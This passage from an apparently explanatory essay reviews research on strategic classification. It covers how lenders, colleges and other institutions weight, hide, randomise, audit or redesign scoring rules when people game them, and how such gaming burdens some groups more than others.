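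If the agency just cut every weight, the scores would bunch together. The lender would know this and stretch them out again, which would restore applicants' reason to game. The agency therefore has to choose weights that leave the lender nothing to gain from adjusting the score, a condition Ball calls obedience. This means that a regression of quality on the score must have a slope of 1.

With only one input, the lender can work back from the score to the input, so the agency can't improve on showing the lender the input itself, at least when both use linear rules. With two or more inputs, the lender can't tell which one produced a high score. The agency can then give one input less weight than the data justify and another more, so that the score is still right on average. Ball proves that this makes decisions more accurate except in special cases, such as when all the inputs are equally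 accurate and equally easy to game.

In his main numerical example, two inputs measure quality with independent errors of variance 1, but gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 on the first input and 2 on the second. The first might be the length of a customer's credit history. The second might be the share of her available credit that she uses, which she can reduce by spreading her spending over several cards. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives these results:

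| Who commits | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| The agency, to its formula | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
| The lender, to its decisions | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The agency moves weight away from the second input, where people differ more in their ability to game it. The lender knows that the score is unbalanced but can't correct it because it can't see both inputs. If it could, it would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289.

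But the agency's commitment reduces the loss by only about 0.15%, and even a lender that committed to its own decisions would reduce it by only 0.6%. Gaming does little damage in this example, since the loss would be 0.333 even with honest inputs. Ball proves that an agency usually helps, but the proof doesn't show whether it helps enough to be worth paying for.

An agency could do more if it had an input that applicants can't game. In the earlier example, suppose one department of the bank collects both the score and the officer's estimate, and gives the staff who set credit limits only a combined figure. Ball's conditions then lead to weights of about 0.52 and 0.285 and a loss of 0.193. Full commitment would reduce the loss from 0.205 to 0.1875, so this arrangement achieves about 70% of that improvement. A bank might therefore restrain itself by keeping the file from the staff who set credit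 limits.

The agency's weighting only works if lenders can't see the inputs, because a lender that had them could undo it. Applicants do know the formula in Ball's model, so his argument gives an agency a reason to withhold inputs from lenders, but not to withhold its weights from applicants, as the German agency SCHUFA did. Because Ball's lender follows the score, EU law might also treat the score as the decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

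The agency also needs to be free of competitive pressure. Ball considers FICO, the American credit-scoring company, a reasonable example because it dominates its market. In a 2024 version of the paper, he put its share at 90%. He leaves open whether competing agencies could achieve the same gains. A rival might win customers by selling lenders the inputs themselves, and each lender would have a reason to buy them.

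Adding random noise to the score doesn't help in Ball's model. Applicants care only about the average decision, so noise makes decisions less accurate without discouraging anyone from gaming. He notes that random weights could discourage gaming by applicants who dislike risk.

### When a lower weight is a mistake

People can game a score heavily without making it less informative, for example if all of a lender's applicants add the same 20 points. This can also hold when some applicants find it easier than others to raise their scores, as long as those are the better applicants, a condition economists associate with Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. If each level of quality leads to a different score, the institution can still infer each applicant's quality, and Frankel and Kartik point out that it then gains no accuracy by departing from the fixed point. An institution therefore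 shouldn't cut a score's weight merely because coaching is widespread. It should first find out whether some people benefit more from coaching for reasons unrelated to their quality.

A score can still become less informative when everyone is equally good at gaming it. If many students reach the maximum of 100 on a test, their scores don't show how they differ. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model of this kind that putting less weight on the score can help even when everyone has the same gaming ability.

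The result can also reverse if the institution values what makes people good at gaming. A college may want students who prepare well for tests, because the same skill will help them in their courses. Frankel and Kartik give gaming ability a share κ of what the institution wants to predict, with the rest going to η. If the two are unrelated, the best weight is higher than the fixed point whenever κ exceeds

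$$\bar\kappa = 1-\frac{\sqrt{1+4m}-1}{2m}$$

With *m* equal to 1, this threshold is about 0.38. If κ is 0.6 and both variances are 1, the fixed point is about 0.56 and the best weight is about 0.64. In this case, students' preparation gives the college useful information, so the college should encourage more of it. The college might still object to the burden of that preparation, which would be a reason to lower the weight again.

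An employer might have a different reason to raise the weight. If it judges workers by their output on a trial project, and that output is itself valuable, the employer gains when they try harder to impress. Frankel and Kartik note that the best weight could then be higher than the fixed point even if effort reveals nothing about talent.

The best weight also depends on how quality relates to gaming ability. On a shopping site, the sellers most willing to buy fake reviews may also be the ones who make worse products. Gaming then narrows the gap in ratings between good and bad products, and the site may need to exaggerate the differences that remain. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight in such cases can be above 1, which is higher than a naive site would choose but still below the fixed point. Committing to a weight can also help much more. In some cases where bad sellers are almost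 always the best at gaming, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the ratings, while the best weight leads to almost no errors.

All of these results come from linear rules, in which each extra point has the same effect on the decision. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that this is restrictive, and Ball describes a case in which a non-linear rule does better than the best linear one, although he thinks that rule is unrealistic. Many real decisions are non-linear because they either accept or reject people. For the earlier lender, committing to a cut-off of 80, instead of the 70 reached by retraining, would remove every mistake that retraining left. In Frankel and Kartik's example, commitment removes about 9% of the loss. Because the lender's committed cut-off is stricter than the retrained one, an institution that accepts or rejects people can't apply their result just by making its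 rule more lenient.

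## Which safeguards reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Giving a score less weight reduces gaming but discards some of its information. An institution can also estimate how people will respond and adjust for that, keep its decision rule secret, make its decisions partly random, check the inputs, or choose inputs that people can raise only by improving. Each can work in the right conditions. The best field evidence supports estimating the response. Many institutions prefer secrecy, but it protects them less than they claim.

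### Building gaming costs into the model

An institution that wants to account for gaming has to know what it costs people. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) measured these costs by paying people to change their behaviour, then built them into the model. The results below come from a July 2023 version of the paper.

Björkegren and colleagues worked in Kenya, where more than a quarter of adults had a loan from a phone-based lender at the time. These lenders score applicants partly on how they use their phones. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who agreed to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded calls, texts, battery use and much else. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people if their phone use suggested they were a certain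 type of person, such as a high earner.

In the first weeks, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. In other weeks it paid a flat amount, to show how people behaved when they had no reason to change. Each extra US cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. A cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

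Björkegren and colleagues assume that moving an input by *b* costs a person cb²/(2γ), where *c* is how hard the input is to move and γ is her gaming ability. If the model gives the input a weight of β, she moves it by γβ/c, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. A standard regression chooses the weights that best fit honest inputs. The robust version chooses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With one input, it minimises

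$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\alpha-\beta\big(x_i+\tfrac{\gamma_i}{c}\,\beta\big)\Big)^2$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is the quality the institution wants to predict, x<sub>i</sub> the honest input and α a constant. The institution doesn't need to know each applicant's gaming ability, only how it varies. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile found gaming about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The standard model for predicting income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts by 0.40 cents each. The robust model cut that penalty to 0.11 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts, and kept most of the weight on calls. In the last part of the experiment, the app paid people according to one model or the other. Some participants knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners, while others saw the exact weights and had a calculator to work out their payment. The table shows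 the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real income.

| Income challenge | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody responds | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Actual error, weights hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Actual error, weights shown | $3.68 | $3.48 |

Björkegren and colleagues found that when people could see the weights, the robust model's error was 5% lower than an ordinary model's. Across all the characteristics tested, it was 12% lower. If nobody had changed their behavior in response to the model, the robust model would have done only a cent worse.

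These results are encouraging, but the test was weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so both models had little information to lose. The income comparison with visible weights rests on 90 weekly observations for one model and 74 for the other, so chance could account for much of the gap. Björkegren and colleagues also suggest that the robust model's small advantage with hidden weights may come from its generally smaller weights. The stakes were only a few dollars, so a real borrower would have more reason to learn the system.

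In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues where gaming was easy, a standard model had an average squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 in use. Retraining made it switch back and forth between two bad rules, and it still hadn't settled after a thousand rounds. The robust model, which accounts for what it costs people to change their behaviour, had an error of 1.94 in use. Its error rose to 10.83 when they gave it costs that were double the true ones and left out how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, so a rough estimate of costs was still far better than none.

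An experiment like the one in Kenya is expensive, and asking experts is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, from researchers to online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but using them substantially improved the simulated results for one characteristic and made almost no difference for the other. Whatever the method, the estimates go out of date when someone finds a new way to change an input, so a lender that doesn't repeat the exercise will be protected only against the older ways.

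Dropping the inputs that are easiest to game is less effective, because some of them are among the most informative. In the simulations, removing them sometimes left a model with almost nothing to predict from.

### Hiding the rule

The Kenyan participants who couldn't see the model's weights were bad at gaming it. When asked to look like high earners, they made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts, the opposite of what the model rewarded, although neither change was distinguishable from chance. Those who saw the weights made about 14 more calls a week. This suggests that secrecy reduces gaming, at least for a while. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and a determined person can spend longer working out what a model rewards. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a man who spent several months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000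 in a day and disappeared.

Institutions often defend secrecy by saying that any disclosure will lead to gaming. The American tax authority, for example, hides both the formula it uses to choose returns for audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that disclosure does harm only under fairly narrow conditions. People must be able to change the input, which rules out facts such as height. The benefit must also outweigh the effort and disadvantages of changing it, along with any other inputs the model considers alongside it. A drug smuggler who learns that the police look for last-minute tickets bought with cash could book early by credit card, but his business may depend on paying cash at the last minute.

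The disclosure must also tell people something they couldn't have guessed. Most people already know, for example, that lenders look at income. Finally, the change in people's behavior must lead to a wrong decision. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count against her has improved. An applicant who changes the name on a form to avoid a model's racial bias has misled the model, but the decision may be fairer as a result.

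An institution can usually reveal a good deal about a model without helping people game it. Cofone and Strandburg consider the outcome the model predicts the safest thing to reveal. If prisoners learn that a parole model predicts rearrest rather than violent crime, they can't use this to lower their scores, but they and the public can object that the police arrest some groups more readily than others. Institutions can often also list a model's inputs without revealing the weights, as Canadian banks do for mortgages.

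Cofone and Strandburg argue mainly from examples, and they may overestimate how well complexity prevents gaming. They say a model with many inputs is hard to game because people would have to understand it and coordinate many changes. That is true of someone applying once on her own, but a coach with a thousand clients can work out the rule once and use it for all of them.

### How much to reveal

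An institution can disclose some information about its decision rule without publishing the whole rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models an institution that names a set of possible rules, one of which is the real one. In this model, partial disclosure can produce fewer mistakes than full disclosure because it can give qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough to imitate them.

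The earlier lender example shows that applicants' behavior depends heavily on the rule. There are ten applicants at each score from 0 to 100, those at 60 or above are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and each added point costs 0.05. Suppose the lender says only that its cut-off is 60, 70 or 80, and applicants consider each equally likely. Reaching the next possible cut-off raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by a third, which is worth about 0.33 to her. She will therefore raise her score if she is 6 points short, at a cost of 0.30, but not if she is 7 points short, when the cost would be 0.35.

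| Real cut-off | Mistakes if applicants know it | Mistakes if they know only that it is 60, 70 or 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 60 |
| 70 | 100 | 40 |
| 80 | 0 | 140 |

Keeping the cut-off vague helps the lender when the cut-off is 60 or 70, because uncertainty discourages unqualified applicants. At 80, it does a lot of harm, because most of the qualified applicants who need to raise their scores no longer think the effort is worthwhile. A strict lender should therefore publish its cut-off, while a lenient one may do better to keep it vague. The lender makes the fewest mistakes with a published cut-off of 80, but qualified applicants then spend a total of 105 to meet it, compared with 21 when they are unsure of the cut-off.

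If a lender never changes its rule, applicants will soon work it out. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers people who can't see the current rule but know past ones, as when universities publish last year's admission cut-offs. They respond to an average of the past rules, weighted towards recent ones, while the institution looks for a good rule by trial and error. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the institution's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember, so a γ of 0.9 means about ten times as many mistakes.

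Hiding the rule also makes the data less reliable. People who know the rule and can't satisfy it have no reason to change their inputs, so the institution sees the original values. If they have to guess the rule, some change their inputs without success, and the institution can't tell what the original values were. However, the result describes the worst possible sequence of applicants, and it concerns institutions that are still learning. An institution that already has the right rule and keeps to it loses nothing in this model.

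Institutions that insist on secrecy may also be protecting themselves. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that institutions make these decisions on the public's behalf but have interests of their own, and that secrecy lets them hide careless or biased models. They cite a model Amazon built to screen job applications, which turned out to disadvantage women. A company with such a model has a motive to warn about gaming whether or not the danger is real.

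Cofone and Strandburg would first require institutions to publish their models' error rates, broken down by group and type of error, because nobody can use these figures to game a model. If the errors fell mostly on one group, or mostly favored the institution, the institution would have to justify its model or reveal more about it.

An institution may have a motive to exaggerate the harm from publishing its model, but that doesn't prove it is exaggerating. In Kenya, showing people the weights reduced the accuracy of standard models by 17% on average, and that of robust models by only 6%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that replacing a secret standard model with a published robust one would have reduced accuracy by less than 8%. Their method can produce such an estimate before anyone reveals the rule, so a court or regulator could ask an institution that objects to openness to show how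 much accuracy it would lose by publishing a robust model.

### Making decisions partly random

A sharp cut-off gives people near it a strong reason to game their scores, because a single point can decide whether they are accepted. If the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score instead, a single point changes their chances less. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg analysed such rules in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020).

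The lender could use a random rule that refuses everyone with a score of 47 or below, accepts everyone with 72 or above, and raises the chance of acceptance by 4 percentage points for each point in between. Another point is then worth 0.04 to an applicant but costs her 0.05, so nobody games. On average, the lender accepts about 31 unqualified applicants and refuses about 31 qualified ones, for a total of 62 mistakes, compared with 200 under a fixed cut-off of 60. A published cut-off of 80 produces no mistakes but costs qualified applicants 105, while the random rule costs them nothing. If a mistake counts as much as one unit of their costs, the random rule is better. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that an institution that cares about both accuracy and what qualified people spend on gaming needs some randomness to do as well as possible.

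Adding noise softens the sharp cut-off here, so it deters gaming even by people who don't mind risk. It did not help in Ball's model of scoring agencies because decisions there already rise smoothly with the score.

The drawback is that the lender treats identical people differently. It refuses 28% of applicants with a score of 65, all of whom are qualified, and accepts 32% of those with a score of 55, so an unqualified applicant will sometimes get a loan when a better one is refused. The lender can honestly tell the better applicant that everyone with her score had the same chance, but that may not satisfy her, and it gives her nothing to correct or appeal against.

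The rule is also fragile. If refused applicants can apply a second time, an extra point near the bottom of the range adds almost 8 percentage points to their overall chance of approval, and gaming becomes worthwhile again. Applicants who can add points for half the usual cost would also game the rule. The lender could deter them by widening the range to 50 points, but it would then make about 125 mistakes. Once gaming has stopped, applicants' scores are no longer manipulated, so a fixed cut-off of 60 would seem to remove every remaining mistake. Braverman and Garg point out that the institution will be tempted to switch, which would bring the gaming back.

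Randomness can also help an institution learn. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proposes a method for choosing among candidate rules, assuming that one of them is perfect. At random times, the institution announces that it will accept the next person whatever her inputs. She has no reason to change them, so the institution sees her honest inputs, later learns whether she was qualified, and discards every candidate rule that would have got her wrong. The rest of the time, it picks one of the surviving rules at random and announces it. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the paper's formula calls for accepting roughly 215 people (about 2%) whatever their inputs.

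Unlike retraining, this would show the lender some scores that applicants hadn't manipulated, but the lender would have to make a couple of hundred loans without any screening. Hutton and colleagues also prove that the advantage of randomness disappears once there are enough applicants, because the worst-case number of mistakes then has the same lower limit as for methods that use no randomness.

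When an institution picks its decision rule at random, some researchers recommend telling people which rule was drawn before they respond. Braverman and Garg's rule, however, works only if people don't know the result of the draw in advance. The difference comes from what the institution knows. A lender that knows what gaming costs applicants can set the odds so that nobody tries it. If a lender is still learning and may face the worst possible sequence of applicants, hiding the draw can lead it to keep making extra mistakes indefinitely.

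### Checking the inputs

An institution can also audit some of the inputs and penalise people who have falsified them. Suppose that a better decision is worth *g* to someone, that falsifying an input costs her *c*, that she has a probability *q* of getting caught, and that the penalty is *F*. Her expected gain is g − c − qF. Audits deter her if this is negative, which means that

$$qF > g-c$$

The probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from the decision minus the cost of getting it.

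If an applicant values a loan at €500 and can buy a convincing false payslip for €200, she gains €300 by cheating. If the penalty costs her €2,000, the lender has to catch more than 15% of people like her to make cheating unprofitable on average. If an audit detects a forgery 60% of the time, the lender must audit more than a quarter of its applicants.

Audits also accuse honest people by mistake. Suppose this happens in 5% of audits. Honesty then carries a risk of its own, and what deters people is only the extra risk from cheating. With *a* for the share of applicants the lender audits, *d* for the chance that an audit exposes a forgery and *e* for the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest person, the condition becomes

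$$a\,(d-e)\,F > g-c$$

The lender now has to audit just over 27% of applicants. Even if the policy works perfectly, so that every applicant is honest, it will wrongly penalise about 14 of every 1,000 applicants. Heavier penalties would let the lender audit fewer applicants, but each mistake would do more harm.

Many institutions can't impose heavy penalties. If the lender can only take back the loan, the penalty is €500. Even if it audited everyone, the expected penalty would be 60% of €500, or €300, and the applicant would break even by cheating. The audit rate needed to deter cheating also differs between people. Someone who can get the payslip for €50 stands to gain €450, and with the €2,000 penalty the lender would have to audit 41% of applicants to deter her. An audit rate set for the typical applicant therefore doesn't deter the most skilled ones.

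This calculation assumes that people know the audit rate and judge small risks correctly, which they may not. An institution that wants to deter them should publish the rate but hide whom it will audit. Cofone and Strandburg cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's warning that if tax inspectors were known to concentrate on certain kinds of people, everyone else would cheat more. Auditing some cases at random prevents anyone from feeling safe. It also lets the institution estimate how much falsification is going on, which it can't do from cases it selected because they looked suspicious.

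Once the audits have deterred everyone, they cost money and find nothing, so a manager looking for savings will want to cut them. The institution has to commit to keeping them even when its own latest figures make them look wasteful, and the same is true of a low weight on a score.

The main weakness of audits is that they can't catch gaming that leaves the record accurate, such as the parents' attic full of unread books. Strict audits may encourage this kind of gaming, because someone deterred from forging a payslip can look for a legal way to make her finances seem better than they are.

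### Rewarding improvement

An institution that can't stop people from responding to its rule can try to make the easiest response a useful one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out when this is possible in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020). In their model, people divide their effort between activities, each activity raises some of the inputs, and the institution sees only the inputs.

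Suppose (the figures are invented) that a student's course grade depends on a test and on homework, and that an hour of effort has these effects:

| An hour spent | Points on the test | Points on homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 4 |
| Cheating on the test | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a student can raise her grade by studying, copying homework or cheating on the test. Studying raises both her homework and test marks, but it raises each more slowly than copying or cheating would. Copying raises her grade most if the test counts for less than 40% of it, and cheating does if the test counts for more than 50%. Between 40% and 50%, studying raises her grade most, so the teacher can get her to study by choosing a weight in that range.

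Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 7 points. Half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying then add 3.5 points to the test and 2 to homework, which beats an hour of studying, so no weights will make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, an institution can't encourage an activity if people can get inputs at least as good in some other way with less effort. When there is no such shortcut, a weighted sum of the inputs is enough, and a more complicated rule wouldn't help. When there is one, the institution has to make the shortcut harder, for example by supervising the test, or find another input.

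Rewarding an input improves people only if raising the input raises the quality behind it. An institution with only past records usually doesn't know which inputs do this, and John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that it can't design rules that cause improvement without finding out. Anyone with a reliable method for designing such rules could use it to discover what causes what, by checking which inputs the rules reward, so designing them must be at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Records of how people behaved before the rule existed generally can't show what causes what. They might show that borrowers with savings accounts repay more often, but not whether opening an account makes anyone more reliable.

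An experiment could settle whether people who change their inputs in response to rewards do any better as a result. The experiment in Kenya measured how far rewards changed people's phone use, but an institution would also need to follow people afterwards to see whether their outcomes improved. Björkegren and colleagues note that a model restricted to inputs that cause the outcome may predict less well, because it has to ignore other inputs that are informative but not worth rewarding.

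The institution can sometimes encourage improvement just by moving its cut-off. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies people who can game, improve or do nothing. Improving costs more than gaming but tends to raise their scores further. In a simplified version, suppose gaming adds up to 10 points at a cost of 0.2, and improving adds up to 20 points at a cost of 0.5 and makes an unqualified person qualified. The lender again has ten applicants at each score.

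| Applicants' original scores | Cut-off of 60 | Cut-off of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 (unqualified) | Improve | Do nothing |
| 50 to 59 (unqualified) | Game | Improve |
| 60 to 69 (qualified) | Do nothing | Game |

With the cut-off at 60, the lender accepts 100 unqualified people who gamed their scores. Raising the cut-off to 70 means gaming no longer gets those people far enough, so they improve instead. The only people who game are then already qualified, so accepting them is not a mistake. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a similar result for a firm that cares only about its own profit. When the firm takes into account how people will respond, it chooses a stricter cut-off, which reduces gaming by unqualified people and increases improvement.

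The proof needs several assumptions about how scores are distributed and how well each response works, and the simplified version suggests why. In that version, 100 people improve at either cut-off, because applicants scoring in the 40s give up when those scoring in the 50s start to improve. The stricter cut-off produces more improvement only if more people score in the 50s than in the 40s. It also fails to produce more if improving costs too much, because everyone who responds will then game, and a stricter cut-off just forces more qualified people to do so. Even in the favourable case, the 100 qualified applicants scoring in the 60s now each bear a cost of 0.2 for something they used to get free.

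An institution could add an easier target, such as a smaller loan at a lower score, to keep people who would otherwise give up. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) shows that this can reduce total improvement. In one of its models, people can't game, and they improve as far as the nearest target within their reach. Suppose there are ten applicants at each score, everyone can improve by up to 20 points, and the only target is 70. Applicants with scores from 50 to 69 improve by 2,100 points in total. Adding a target of 60 brings in those with scores from 40 to 49 and raises the total to 2,650, although those with scores in the 50s now stop at 60. But if the lender has no applicants below 50, adding the target reduces the total from 2,100 to 1,100.

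## Who gains and who loses when some people can game more easily?

When one group can game a model more easily than another, a single cut-off can't classify everyone correctly, and the mistakes favour the first group.

### Two groups with the same true scores

In the earlier example, where all applicants could game equally well, a cut-off of 80 produced no mistakes. Now suppose there are two groups, A and B, each with ten applicants at every whole score from 0 to 100. People with true scores of 60 or more are still qualified, and acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. Members of A give up 0.05 for each added point, so they can raise their scores by up to 20 points. Members of B give up 0.10 and can raise theirs by up to 10.

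| Cut-off | Unqualified A accepted | Unqualified B accepted | Qualified B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A cut-off of 80 sorts A correctly, but members of B with true scores from 60 to 69 can't reach it. A cut-off of 70 sorts B correctly but lets in members of A with true scores from 50 to 59. Every cut-off from 70 to 80 results in 100 mistakes and 100 more loans to A than to B. Raising the cut-off within that range only replaces loans to unqualified members of A with refusals of qualified members of B.

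Suppose a bad loan costs the lender 50 and turning away a good customer costs it 20. Its mistakes then cost 5,000 with a cut-off of 70 and 2,000 with a cut-off of 80, so it will choose 80, and everyone it wrongly refuses will belong to B. The more an institution worries about bad approvals, the stronger its reason to set a cut-off that wrongly refuses members of B.

Separate cut-offs, 80 for A and 70 for B, would remove every mistake. But as Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) point out in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, institutions can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially when the groups are divided by a legally protected characteristic. Separate cut-offs would also impose a higher total cost on qualified members of A (105) than on those of B (55).

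Hu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. If every change is at least as hard for B as for A, any cut-off worth considering errs only by accepting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. This holds even when the institution knows exactly how hard each change is for each group. They prove the same for rules with several inputs if, for each group, raising a given input by one point is equally hard wherever it starts.

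The tie between 70 and 80 depends on every point being equally hard to gain. Suppose instead that points get harder to gain higher up the scale, while scores are still evenly spread and each point still takes B a fixed multiple of the effort it takes A. The strictest of these cut-offs then makes the fewest mistakes, and all its mistakes are refusals of qualified members of B. If points get easier to gain higher up, the most lenient cut-off is best. The last few marks on an exam are often the hardest to gain, so the first case may be more common.

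### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule *f* as

$$B_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

Here *x* is a person's honest inputs, *x′* is any set of inputs the rule accepts, and *y* = 1 means the person is qualified. The social burden is the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

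The definition includes people who decide that acceptance isn't worth the cost. In the example, qualified members of B actually spend 55 in total whether the cut-off is 70 or 80, but at 80 a hundred of them have given up. Counting what those people would have needed to spend gives a truer picture:

| Cut-off | Burden on A | Burden on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
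| 80 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution can't recover accuracy lost to gaming without raising this burden. They start from the cut-off that would be most accurate if nobody gamed. Once people do game, any rule more accurate than this one imposes a larger social burden. The proof assumes that everyone faces the same costs, that the cost rises with how qualified someone tries to look, and that looking less qualified is free.

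They argue that institutions should often settle for a cut-off between the two extremes. For instance, an aid agency that uses a model after a disaster wants to reach people who may find it very hard to change the model's inputs. It also has little money, so it can't ignore gaming by people who don't need help.

The gap between groups can arise in two ways. The first is that changing inputs takes more money or effort for one group than for the other. If every change takes B κ times as much as it takes A, and qualified people in both groups have the same inputs, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, so it grows whenever the institution becomes stricter. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let academics of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, apparently because the men had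 more time for research during that year.

The second is a difference between groups in the scores qualified people start with, even if changing an input is equally hard for everyone. Grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone who learned the language as an adult. Careful applicants who learned it as adults therefore start with lower scores than careful native speakers and must raise them more to be accepted.

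Credit scores show this second pattern. Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cut-off therefore widened the gap in burden, however hard the researchers assumed it was to gain each point. Because they had to assume this difficulty, the study shows which group bears more of the burden but not how large the burden is in practice. The researchers also treated the recorded scores as unmanipulated, although some borrowers had probably already raised theirs.

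If an institution measures what qualified people gain after subtracting their costs, the groups still differ, but a stricter rule doesn't always widen the gap. In the example, the difference between the groups' total net gains is 50 at cut-offs of both 80 and 90.

### Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs

To remedy this, the institution could help B with its costs, for example by paying for test preparation. Suppose the lender has a cut-off of 70 because it most wants to avoid refusing good customers. It now offers to pay half of what members of B spend on raising their scores. Both groups then pay 0.05 per point, so the lender can sort everyone correctly by moving the cut-off to 80.

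| | Cut-off of 70, no subsidy | Cut-off of 80, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's mistakes | 100 | 0 |
| Loans to A | 510 | 410 |
| Total spending by A | 105 | 105 |
| Loans to B | 410 | 410 |
| Total spending by B | 55 | 105 |

Members of B get the same loans as before and spend almost twice as much, even with the subsidy. Members of A lose 100 loans. Only the lender gains, and only if avoiding the mistakes is worth more to it than the 105 it pays out.

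Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can have this effect. In one example, with scores from 0 to 100, the institution pays about 44% of B's costs and raises its cut-off from 39.8 to 54.6. Someone in B with a true score of 36 previously spent 0.37 to be accepted and now spends 0.93. People in B with true scores between 30 and 34.8 are qualified and used to be accepted, but can no longer afford to get in.

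The proof shows only that such cases exist. In another of the paper's examples, the harm is tiny because the cut-off rises by just 0.2 points. The subsidy's effect also depends on the starting cut-off. If the lender in the table had begun with a cut-off of 80, the subsidy would have helped B, whose members would have gained 100 loans for an extra 50 in spending.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an institution can avoid the harm by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. But a lender that kept its cut-off at 70 would now also accept 100 unqualified members of B, so it would be paying for a subsidy that made its decisions worse. B can therefore rely on the subsidy only if the lender also commits to a cut-off.

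Subsidising improvement instead of gaming avoids part of this problem. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models an institution that lowers the cost of genuine improvement but not the cost of manipulation. Under certain conditions on costs, larger subsidies leave the institution better off, and large enough ones narrow the gap between groups in how many people improve. The gap in what people must pay also disappears as the subsidy approaches the full cost, almost by definition, because improvement becomes free for everyone.

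### Unequal knowledge of the rule

Two groups that can change their inputs equally easily can still fare differently if one group knows more about the rule. Milli and colleagues mention high-achieving students from poor families, many of whom never apply to selective colleges even though financial aid typically makes those colleges cheaper for them.

Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model people who can't see the rule and try to work it out from their friends' applications and scores. They can learn only about inputs on which their friends differ. Suppose a bank gives equal weight to savings and prompt payment, and both improve people's reliability equally. Friends in group A differ in both. Nobody in group B has savings, so its members can't tell that savings count. They work only on prompt payment and improve half as much as group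 A, even though each change takes the same effort for both groups.

The bank can narrow the gap by rewarding what both groups can see. To maximize total improvement, it would give prompt payment twice the weight of savings, according to the paper's formulas.

However, Bechavod and colleagues prove that some groups can get worse even when the institution chooses its rule to improve people as much as possible. Suppose (with invented figures) that the bank gives savings three times the weight of prompt payment because one group has learned only about savings. In another group, B, people with 6 more points for savings tend to have 10 fewer for prompt payment. They score 8 points higher under the bank's rule (3 × 6 − 10), so their friends copy both habits. If the two inputs matter equally for repayment, those friends become 4 points less reliable. Bechavod and colleagues also find that all groups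 can improve when their information hardly overlaps, because the bank can then encourage each group through inputs to which the others don't respond.

Knowing a little about the rule can also be worse than knowing nothing. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study people who receive a distorted account of how much each input counts. If they take it at face value and there is only one input, their average gain after costs is

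$$\frac{\theta^2-\sigma^2}{2a}$$

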